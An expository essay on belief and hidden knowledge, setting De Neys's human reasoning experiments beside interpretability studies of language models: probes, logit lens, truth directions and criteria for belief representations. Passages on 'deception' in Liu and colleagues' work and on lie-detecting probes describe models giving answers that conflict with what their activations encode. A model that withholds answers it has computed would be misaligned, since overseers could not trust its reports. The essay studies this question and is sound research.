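De Neys replies that fast and slow responses probably share some of their reasons. In moral reasoning, for example, someone might quickly approve of killing one person to save five because they enjoy killing, or because they feel that saving more people is better. Both reasons lead to the utilitarian response, but only the second has anything to do with utilitarianism. He finds it unlikely that, across logical, moral and cooperative problems, people have accidentally learned cues that merely correlate with the correct response. He thinks it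 more likely that practice has made the proper reasoning partly automatic. But he says that there is little direct evidence for this process, and that the extent of the overlap is an open empirical question.

The range of problems gives his reply some weight, but the cues need not be accidental. An experimenter who makes arguments invalid by inserting "not" creates the association, and a different shortcut could work in each kind of problem. Still, matching cannot explain every finding. In the skin-conductance study's arguments about crows and wings, all the sentences are affirmative whether or not the conclusion follows, and Jo's problem involves no logical argument. Handley and colleagues suggest a compromise in which people use simple shortcuts that nevertheless reflect how probable things are. Frey, De Neys and Bago (2016) had been similarly cautious in *The Jury of Intuition*, suggesting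 that intuitions might be "quasi-logical".

This is a serious weakness in the argument about Ana and Ben. The evidence makes it likely that some biased reasoners register a feature of the problem that favours the other answer. But it does not show that they represent the principle that makes that feature relevant, and in the experiments on matching there is good reason to think they don't.

### Mixed cases

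A dispositionalist can describe Ana without deciding between these explanations. She has many of the dispositions of someone who believes Jo is probably a man, since she says so and would presumably bet on it. She may also have some of the dispositions of someone who believes the group sizes point the other way, such as feeling uneasy about her answer and quickly accepting a correction. Schwitzgebel could treat her as an in-between case, like Ellen with her Spanish nouns.

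Doubt alone would not make Ana one, because her dispositions would also have to be inconsistent with one another. The thinking-aloud experiment suggests this happens, because most participants never mentioned the group sizes even though conflict slowed them down. Experimenters could look for further inconsistencies by asking Ana to set odds for a bet, explain her answer or advise a friend who was about to choose.

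Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that these dispositions need an explanation, and theirs is that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another. They borrow an example from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because he never considered them together. Ana might likewise store her knowledge about samples in one fragment and her stereotypes about engineers in another.

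Separate storage explains how someone can fail to notice a contradiction, but Ana's reaction suggests that both pieces of information affect her at the same time. Her case better fits another part of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, which says that a representation can be accessible to some mental systems and not others. Her knowledge about samples might be accessible to the system that sets her confidence but not to the one that produces her speech. That would explain her reaction, but so would a tendency for large numbers to draw her towards "woman", which the experiments so far do not rule out.

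Calling Ana an in-between believer describes her as a whole, but it does not settle whether some state inside her has the content that group sizes matter.

### What a parallel argument would need

Anyone who wanted to make the same argument about another kind of system would have to find an internal signal that appears in some cases and not in others when the system gives the same answer. They would also have to deal with the explanations that make the human evidence inconclusive:

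| Possible explanation of the signal | Control |
|---|---|
| The cases also differ in behaviour | Match them on confidence, speed and answers to related questions as well as on the final answer |
| One problem is harder than the other | Add equally hard problems in which nothing conflicts with the principle |
| Two answers compete, but the principle plays no part | Add problems in which the answers compete for another reason, such as two opposing stereotypes |
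| The system responds to a surface feature | Use problems in which that feature and the principle favour different answers, as Ghasemi and colleagues did |
| The signal is common in other situations | Measure how often it appears when the principle is irrelevant to the task |
| The system has learned during the test to expect conflicts | Analyse the first problem separately, or use problems of a new kind |

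Good control problems should also differ as little as possible from the conflict problems. In an example from De Neys, people try to draw a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large tray holds 100, 9 of them red. The small tray offers the better chance, at 10 per cent against 9, but many people choose the large one because it contains more red marbles. In the control version, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so it offers both more red marbles and the better chance. The two versions differ in the colour of only two marbles, so a crude cue such as the large number of white marbles is almost the same in both.

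Researchers can hardly have a person such as Ana solve the same problem again with only her conflict reaction removed. In a system that allowed this, they could test whether the signal affected the system's confidence or merely accompanied it. They could also test whether removing the signal impaired judgements that depend on group sizes while leaving responses to other kinds of conflict unchanged. Such a selective effect would be much better evidence of what the signal is about than its appearance alongside a wrong answer.

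## Do language models compute answers that they do not give?

Researchers can record every activation in a language model and rerun the same prompt as often as they like, which they can't do with Ana or Ben. This lets them look for something like Ana's doubt. For example, when a model gives a wrong answer, they can check its activations for a trace of the correct one.

### Conflicts with what a model has memorised

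A document that contradicts something a model memorised during training is the closest counterpart to a conflict problem. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* describes a 2024 experiment on Meta's Llama3-8B. Researchers first asked the model questions without any document, to find out what it had memorised, then asked each question again with a document that either supported or contradicted the memorised answer. Just before the model began its answer, a probe could identify with about 90 per cent accuracy which kind of document the model had read. The probe did no better than chance in the earliest layers and was most accurate at the 14th. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would follow the document or its memory, was most accurate about two layers later.

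This resembles the human findings, but De Neys's most informative comparison involved people who gave the same answer to both versions of a problem. The probe compared all the contradicting documents with all the supporting ones, and a model that follows a contradicting document also changes its answer. The probe may therefore have partly detected that the model was about to change its answer. It may also have detected signs that someone had altered a document, such as a name that did not fit the surrounding text.

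Contradictions can also arise within a model's memory. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (January 2026), Pham, Borkakoty and Hou gave four models further training on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. For half of these people, the training data included two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as which university the person had attended. They also trained a copy of each model without the contradicting biographies.

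The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They calculated the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one token is certain. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the twins' entropy fell together until about layer 40. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the twin without contradictions and rose towards 1 in the other. The remaining three models showed the same pattern.

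Copying activations from the twin without contradictions into the conflicted models, at the single most effective layer, switched 21 to 67 per cent of their answers about fictional people and 14 to 43 per cent of their answers about real-world facts. Pham and colleagues found no set of components that handled conflicts in general, though they do not claim to have proved that none exists. They suggest that separate components retrieve the competing facts and the stronger signal determines the answer. If so, these models have no counterpart of the anterior cingulate, which reacts to many kinds of conflict. They would be more like the car buyer whom Brett Hayes and his colleagues describe, for whom competing cues are enough to slow a decision. This kind of conflict may be detectable without looking inside the model, because the entropy after the last layer can be calculated from its output probabilities.

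Neither experiment measured a clear counterpart of arousal, which can rise whatever a person is reacting to. The closest measure was in the experiment with documents, which recorded how unevenly activity was spread over the numbers in an activation. Activity was spread more unevenly when the model followed the document than when it followed its memory. Like arousal, this unevenness is a general feature of the system's state. But the researchers used it to compare two ways of resolving a conflict, so it does not show how the model reacts to conflict itself.

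### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a model whose answers seem to show no understanding. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half were foils, each made by changing the meaning of a valid conclusion in one respect. For example, a valid conclusion might be that an application builds successfully and a module counts as tested, while its foil swapped "application" and "module".

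The model answered YES 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. But a linear probe on its 18th layer separated valid conclusions from foils with an AUC of 0.964. The arguments had 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training. Even for foils made from almost the same words as the valid conclusion, the AUC was about 0.90.

Some of this success came not from logic but from the fact that many foils sound implausible on their own. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, the AUC was still 0.817. But for foils that swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592, so in those cases the probe relied mostly on information about how the conclusion related to the premises.

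The researchers then examined the logit margin between YES and NO, which requires no probe. YES had the higher logit on every trial, but its lead tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. The margin alone separated valid conclusions from foils with an AUC of 0.887. For example, if two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.2, and two foils have margins of 2.7 and 2.3, the model prints YES for all four because every margin is above zero. A rule that printed YES only for margins above 2.93 would classify all four correctly.

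In the real data, the margins of valid conclusions and foils overlapped. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and the best threshold was about 2.93. Using this threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent on structures not used to choose it. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well, but relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

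Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin moved very close to zero and accuracy rose to 82 per cent, while the ranking of trials by margin stayed similar (rank correlation 0.79). The examples seem mainly to have corrected the bias towards YES, and probably did not teach the model much logic. Accuracy rose to 90 per cent when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, which suggests that the extra text allowed further computation.

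The bias towards one answer also varied with the wording of the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). But this bias could not explain every failure. In one version of the task, where a larger model with 4 billion parameters had to answer with arbitrary letters, its margins ranked the conclusions in almost perfectly reversed order (an AUC of 0.03), which no choice of threshold can correct.

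### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's printed answers might reveal nothing about whether a conclusion is valid:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A different threshold |
| Concealment | About 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
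| Absence | Low | Low | Neither |

Concealment is possible because the margin depends on only one direction in the final activation. Suppose an activation had two numbers, and the model calculated its margin from the first while validity affected only the second. A probe could then read validity perfectly, even though the margin contained no information about it. The model that always answered YES was mostly miscalibrated, because its margin was informative about validity. The probe's AUC was still 0.076 higher than the margin's, which the researchers count as slight concealment.

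They used a maze task to check that their method would not find hidden knowledge everywhere. The model read a series of moves by an ant on a grid and had to say whether the ant ended at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the positions alone gave no clue to the answer. The model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so they concluded that the knowledge was absent. This shows only that a linear probe found almost nothing, since the activations could hold the answer in a more complicated form.

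For paths of two or three moves, the margin reached an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. These figures are in some tension with the researchers' conclusion that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the logits. A rough comparison is how far each AUC exceeds 0.5. The margin's excess was 83 per cent of the probe's in the logic task but only 43 per cent in the short mazes. The maze task was also the one in which implausible foils could not help the probe.

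### What remains when behaviour includes probabilities

The margin belongs to the second grade of behavioural evidence because it is a property of the model's output probabilities. The 1,200 answers were identical because the program always chose the more probable token. If the program instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, a smaller margin would produce more NOs, so an observer who saw only the printed answers could estimate the margin from many samples.

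A model with no information about validity could also have printed YES 1,200 times, but its probabilities would have been different, and four worked examples would probably have helped it less. The two models would therefore differ in their dispositions. A dispositionalist could accept everything about this experiment except the suggestion that behaviour failed to reveal what the model knew, because only the printed answers to a single prompt failed to reveal it.

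The remaining gap is small in the larger models that Villuri and colleagues tested on the logic task:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of printed answers | 50% | 93% | 85% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's printed answers were less accurate than the middle one's because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin was only about 0.01 in both models, barely distinguishable from zero, but the gap may not disappear in the much larger models that people now use. The tasks were also artificial, and the researchers did not change any activations to test whether the models used the information the probe found.

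### Evidence for larger gaps

Other researchers have found much larger gaps, mostly with questions of fact. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, reported that a model's activations differ depending on whether it is processing a genuine answer or a made-up one. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. The probes worked best on the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

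Orgad and colleagues compared their probes with scores based on the model's output. Some of these scores used the logits of the answer's tokens. Another, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe reached an AUC of 0.85 on trivia questions, compared with 0.75 for the best output-based score. On WinoBias, which tests whether stereotypes about occupations affect how a model interprets pronouns, the figures were 0.92 and 0.59. Because AUC does not depend on a threshold, a constant bias towards one answer cannot explain these differences. They also report cases in which the activations indicated the correct answer even though the model consistently produced a wrong one.

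Villuri and colleagues urge caution about experiments in which models write their own answers. When they asked models to write conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Small models often failed visibly, by writing fragments. Such cues are less likely to explain results on trivia, where a wrong name can look just like a right one. Still, the finding shows why a probe should have to beat a classifier given only the text.

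*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal measure of hidden knowledge. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculates the fraction of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. If the correct answers are "NYC" and "New York City" and there are three wrong cities, there are six pairs. A probe that ranks five of them correctly scores 0.83, and an output-based method that ranks four correctly scores 0.67, so the probe's relative advantage is 25 per cent. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal scoring method does clearly better, on average over many questions, than every possible output-based one.

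One study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about facts such as people's spouses and books' authors. Each model produced 1,000 answers to every question. A linear probe beat all three output-based scores, including P(True), by an average of 40 per cent. The advantage was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer, and in 9 per cent of the questions the probe scored it above every wrong answer. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples may still have some probability, since one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would be missing from 37 per cent of such sets. But these models' output probabilities identified the correct answer less well than the probe did.

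This is better evidence of concealment than the all-YES experiment because Gekhman and colleagues included output probabilities in the comparison. It still does not meet their own definition, which requires the probe to outperform every possible output-based score, because they tried only three such scores and one wording of each question. They also trained the probe, but not the output-based scores, on labelled examples.

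The gap between probes and output-based scores seems to depend heavily on the questions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because people often get them wrong. On four models, probes reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while output-based scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. On three ordinary sets of questions, P(True) did about as well as a simple probe. In the table below, the TruthfulQA and ordinary-question results come from this paper, the trivia and WinoBias results from Orgad and colleagues, and the logic and maze results from Villuri and colleagues.

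| Task | Model | Best output-based AUC | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Logic | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Short mazes | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary questions | Qwen2-7B | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.97 |
| Trivia | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| WinoBias | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The two largest gaps are on tasks where a stereotype or a popular misconception favours the wrong answer, as in many of De Neys's problems. One explanation is that the model gives the popular answer while its activations also carry information against it. But a probe trained on labelled misconceptions might instead learn to detect features typical of misconceptions. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on other sets of questions, and sometimes worse.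 We would expect better results if the probes had found a general signal of falsehood. Training on several sets together improved the results considerably in the larger models.

Other results suggest that the signal does not depend only on wording. Answer length predicted almost nothing, and a probe still reached an AUC of 0.93 on paraphrased answers to new questions. When the researchers pushed a Qwen2-7B model's activations along the probe's direction while it wrote, its error rate ranged from 61 per cent at one extreme to 52 per cent at the other. Pushing in random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The direction therefore has a small influence on what the model says. However, the probes read only answers that the researchers supplied. Their high AUCs show that the models could distinguish these answers internally, but not that the models had worked out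 the right answer before giving a wrong one.

### Finding the right answer in the middle layers

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the correct answer in the activations of models that were about to answer wrongly. They asked eight models the same 500 factual questions and examined the questions where the correct answer's first token did not have the highest logit among meaningful tokens. They counted the answer as readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight answers to similar questions.

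The logit lens recovered the correct answer in 23 to 42 per cent of these failures, depending on the model. A version of the lens adjusted for each layer recovered it in 33 to 43 per cent, and a trained probe in 27 to 31 per cent. A probe trained on random labels found the "right" answer only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, so the result is not just an effect of training the probe. But the three methods often picked out different questions, and all three agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of the failures.

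This disagreement makes it hard to say that a particular model had computed a particular answer. Ruscio and Thompson reject the idea that a readable token amounts to a belief. Finding the first token also doesn't establish the whole answer. When they raised the correct token's score to the level typical of successful answers, the model began with that token in 83 to 92 per cent of cases but completed a correct answer in only 31 to 38 per cent. The edit worked no better when the answer had been readable beforehand. Its success also doesn't show that the model had the answer, because the researchers used the correct answer to make the edit.

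They also found questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and wrongly with another. Copying the residual stream from about three-quarters of the way through the successful run into the failing run produced the correct first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with at most 12 per cent when they copied it from a successful run on a different question. There were only 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts for each model, but they show that an answer missing from one reply may appear in the reply to a slightly different prompt. Researchers can find this difference in behaviour without a probe.

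A model's replies sometimes conflict even within one conversation. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models general rules about imaginary things and then added new facts, some of which undermined an earlier conclusion. After each new fact, they asked whether the conclusion still held and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had accepted a conclusion and the next fact defeated it, the model correctly said 95 per cent of the time that the fact weakened the conclusion, but only 20 per cent of the time that the conclusion no longer held.

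Both verdicts are in the model's printed replies, even though it looks as if the model knows the right answer and fails to give it. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact first, four of the five models they retested also became much worse at recognising that the fact weakened the conclusion, with Gemma-4-31B's accuracy falling from 97 to 26 per cent. Answering the other question first had apparently helped these models, so a correct reply to the second question does not show that the model had already worked out that answer when it replied to the first.

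### Confabulation, heterogeneity and "deception"

Even when a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, it may not be detecting answers that the model knows and withholds. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, distinguish three kinds of mismatch:

- In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers do better on others.
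- In what they call "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.

They put the last term in quotation marks because it implies nothing about intention. Establishing whether a model ever lies deliberately would require other evidence. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions. On two of the sets, the probe and the model rarely disagreed confidently, and when they disagreed, the model was right nearly as often as the probe. On science questions, GPT-J's own answers were 84.1 per cent correct and the probe's 88.6 per cent, but averaging their probabilities gave 90.5 per cent. Because the average beat the probe, the model's output must sometimes have contained information that the probe had missed.

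"Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements, where GPT-J's answers were 50.4 per cent correct and the probe's were 71.0 per cent correct. The all-YES experiment suggests that a strong bias towards one answer could explain this. If GPT-J had such a bias, it could be confidently wrong about many statements that the probe classified correctly. The 2023 classification would count all of these as "deception", even if a different threshold corrected most of them. The accuracies alone do not show whether this happened, but Liu and colleagues thought that a better prompt would probably change the results on CREAK substantially.

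The later experiments also make it harder to classify an individual answer. Three reasonable methods can give different results about which correct answers are readable, so the same mistake might count as "deception" with one probe and confabulation with another. Liu and colleagues also found that when they trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its replies became more accurate than the probe on two of the three sets of questions. Some of a probe's advantage may therefore come from being trained on labelled examples that were not used to train the model.

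Heterogeneity, where the probe and the model are each right in some cases that the other gets wrong, is still a useful description of the small gap between them in newer models. On the logic task, Villuri and colleagues report that the model with 4 billion parameters made 82 mistakes and that a probe was right in 63 per cent of these cases, or about 52. But the probe was right on 95 per cent of all 1,200 trials, so it must also have been wrong in about 30 cases where the model was right. Someone who always trusted the probe when the two disagreed would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

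## When does a readable signal count as a representation?

A probe can read a property from a model's activations even when nothing the model does depends on that property. Similarly, a detective may be able to tell where a visitor has been walking from the mud on their shoes, even if the visitor never noticed the mud.

Suppose someone out of sight repeatedly tosses one of two coins and occasionally swaps them. The first coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. A listener who hears only the results can calculate the probability that the first coin is in use, which rises after a run of heads. This is an example of a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state produces the observed results. Researchers call the listener's probabilities a "belief state", though the term doesn't imply belief in the philosophical sense.

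*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which language models read sequences produced by such processes. When the hidden state changed slowly, a linear probe could read the correct belief state well from the first three layers. But copying activations from another run into those layers didn't change the model's predictions as expected, even when the researchers replaced the whole residual stream. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe was again accurate, but the copying failed entirely. The information was present, but the predictions apparently didn't depend on it at that point. A failed copy doesn't prove that a model never uses the information, because later layers may obtain it again from other positions in the text.

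### What the usual controls rule out

A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 adjustable weights. With only 1,000 training statements, training can almost always find weights that reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test a probe on new examples and check that a probe trained on shuffled labels does no better than chance. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports this shuffled-label check for probes that decode other people's beliefs from language models' activations. The probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, but the accuracy of the real probes could still fall when the researchers reworded a prompt without changing its meaning.

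The shuffled-label check shows only that the activations carry information related to the label. The text alone may contain that information, as Villuri and colleagues found when models wrote their own conclusions. Researchers therefore also compare probes with classifiers trained on the text or on another model's activations.

Testing a probe on a new subject guards against a different mistake, because a probe trained on statements about cities may have learned something specific to cities that doesn't help with statements about animals. Even if the probe works on the new subject, the model may not use the information the probe reads. Researchers can test this by changing the model's activations along the probe's direction, but they need to compare the effect with that of changes in random directions, as Cho and colleagues did, because any large change may affect what a model writes.

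### How early truth probes failed on negation

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on five subjects, and the probes did well when tested on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a 33-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. They then tested whether probes trained on statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" could judge negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

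The table gives the range of accuracy across the three tested layers. About half the statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

| Subject | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on negations about the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

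If adding "not" to a statement had no effect on a probe's output, a probe with 82 per cent accuracy on the affirmative statements would have only 18 per cent accuracy on their negations. The results for scientific facts lie between 18 per cent and chance, so the probes seem to respond only partly to negation. Accuracy in the last column was low even though the training data included the affirmative versions of the test statements.

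Suppose an activation contains two relevant numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and −1 otherwise. The two numbers are always equal for affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on these could use either number or both. On negated statements, a probe that uses only the second number will always be wrong, and a probe that adds the two will get 0 whether the statement is true or false. Training on both kinds of statement would teach the probe to rely on the first number.

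Levinstein and Herrmann expected that training on more negations and other combinations of sentences would produce better probes. Later classifiers were more accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 classifier by Bürger and colleagues that used the 12th layer of Llama-3-8B and correctly classified 94 per cent of unambiguous truths and lies. It concludes from such results that the model determines in its early to middle layers whether a statement is true. The results support the weaker claim that information about truth is available in those layers.

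### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

The failure on negation led the same two philosophers to ask what a probe should be looking for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Criterion | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded verdicts are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Check them against settled facts that are common in the training data |
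| Coherence | The verdicts fit together and do not depend on wording | Compare verdicts on a statement, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects | Fit a probe to statements about cities and apply it unchanged to statements about numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to produce its output | Push the state from "true" towards "false" and see whether answers that depend on it get worse |

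Accuracy is a criterion because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. The criterion also resembles Davidson's assumption that a speaker is mostly right. But testing accuracy requires questions with known answers, which excludes questions such as whether humans have free will or whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. Accuracy is also a poor guide to systematically false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose first finding a method that works reliably on true beliefs, then extending it to false ones.

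Researchers can test whether a probe's outputs are coherent without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. If a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "even" and 0.8 to "odd", it is not reading a coherent set of beliefs. Passing the test does not show that a probe is reading beliefs, because many other properties are coherent too, such as being true according to a particular novel.

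Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, and they accept that it would still have beliefs in some sense. But a probe fitted to one subject would then be no help with others, including those where people most want to know what the model believes. As weak evidence against uniformity, they cite Marks and Tegmark's 2023 finding that the direction in activation space that separates truth from falsehood seems to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

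Use is the hardest criterion to test. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an experimenter shifts the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, the state appears to guide its advice. But a system that aimed to deceive people would also benefit from accurate information and would give different advice, so predicting a belief's effect requires knowing what else influences the output.

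These four criteria don't settle what it is for a model to represent something. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many theories of belief require no internal representation at all. They look inside models because they think models' behaviour provides too little evidence, and because researchers can inspect and alter a network far more easily than a brain. Someone who thinks beliefs are dispositions could still use all four criteria to gather evidence about a model's dispositions.

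### How well do models meet the criteria?

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria to a range of models. They used linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads, the separate units that bring in information from other positions. The results differ by criterion:

- **Accuracy:** large models' activations were highly sensitive to whether a statement was true.
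- **Use:** pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour.
- **Coherence:** this was only moderate across models. The tests used calibrated probes, whose scores should match how often they are right, and probes applied to data sets other than their own.
- **Uniformity:** training on varied data produced directions for truth that were consistent across subjects.

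Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for individual heads especially encouraging. They conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief according to some standard philosophical theories, including a minimal form of functionalism.

The result on use is an advance on probes that only read activations. The result on uniformity is less decisive, because a probe trained on many subjects tends to find whatever they have in common. The evidence would be stronger if a direction learned from one subject worked on all the others. Coherence was only moderate, which matters because coherence helps distinguish a belief about the world from a reaction to a particular sentence. But people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, so this result is stronger evidence against a simple store of true and false labels than against belief in general.

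In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied use by tracking two competing answers while a model reasoned. They gave the model a question and a false claim, for example that the capital of France is New York. The model then wrote out its reasoning and gave a final answer.

The researchers decoded each activation by copying it into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe something, then checking whether the description mentioned "Paris" or "New York". They did this across many layers and positions. If "Paris" appeared for 60 per cent of the activations and "New York" for 15 per cent, the difference in dominance would be 0.45 in favour of Paris.

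In Gemma-3-27B, the median difference on factual questions was 0.45 in favour of the true answer when the prompt contained no false claim. It fell to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the false answer in a neutral sentence, and to −0.35, favouring the false answer, when the prompt asserted it. Mentioning the false answer therefore had much less effect than asserting it. The difference also tended to favour whichever answer the model finally chose.

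The researchers then amplified the answer that the model had not chosen by repeatedly adding an activation associated with it. This moved the logit margin in the expected direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, task and answer, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If the margin in favour of Paris fell from 4 to 3, the intervention counted as a success even though Paris would still have the higher logit. These results are good evidence that the decoded state influences the choice, but not that it usually determines it.

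Calling the decoded state a belief is more debatable. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs as representations of concepts that arise in response to an input, and think they guide behaviour whether or not they are true. An activation that leads to "New York" might mean that the model takes the claim to be true, or that it is about to discuss the claim or go along with it. When the prompt told Gemma to treat the user as authoritative, the median fell to −0.49, even though the instruction contained nothing about the facts in question.

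### True, widely believed or easily recalled?

Even if a model uses the state that a probe reads, the researcher may have given the state the wrong label. Several properties often go together:

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Easily recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is the capital of Norway | No | No | No |
| People use only 10 per cent of their brains | No | Yes | Yes |
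| An obscure person's correct birthplace | Yes | No | No |

A training set that contained only statements like the first two would fit all three descriptions. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers need well-settled facts for training, and that these tend to be widely accepted and easy to verify. Statements like the last two can distinguish between the descriptions, but researchers have to think of each rival description before they can test it.

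Sometimes a linear probe can't distinguish between two descriptions of what a model represents. In the coin example, if *p* is the probability that the first coin is in use for the next toss, the probability of heads is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*. A linear probe that can read one of these probabilities from the activations can therefore be adjusted to read the other, so it can't show whether the model keeps track of the coin or only predicts the next result. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar case, a process called Mess3. When the two quantities aren't equivalent in this way, researchers can check whether activations contain more information about the hidden state than the predictions do.

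Computer code offers more objective labels, because researchers can run a program and see whether it passes its tests. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared models' activations for correct and incorrect solutions to the same programming task. The direction that best captured the difference identified correct programs better than the models' output probabilities or stated confidence did. For example, when the task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, CodeLlama 7B gave a higher probability to an incorrect solution that used the odd positions than to a correct one.

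Popular opinion is unlikely to explain these results, but other features of the programs might. In that example, the wrong program is a loop of several lines and the correct one is a single compact expression, so a classifier might respond to style. The researchers also used their method to choose the best of several programs. On one benchmark, this increased the share of tasks solved by an average of 21.3 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent for an existing trained ranking method. The small difference suggests that most of the benefit is available without reading the activations in this way.

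### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether its answer is true. For example, Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but text about him mentions Chicago so often that a model may name Chicago as his birthplace. The model would be relying on the same kind of association that produces many of its correct answers.

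To find errors of this kind, the researchers asked models 12,293 factual questions and blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the position where the answer begins. If this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as "associated" with the subject. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, such as a guess at an unknown person's birthplace.

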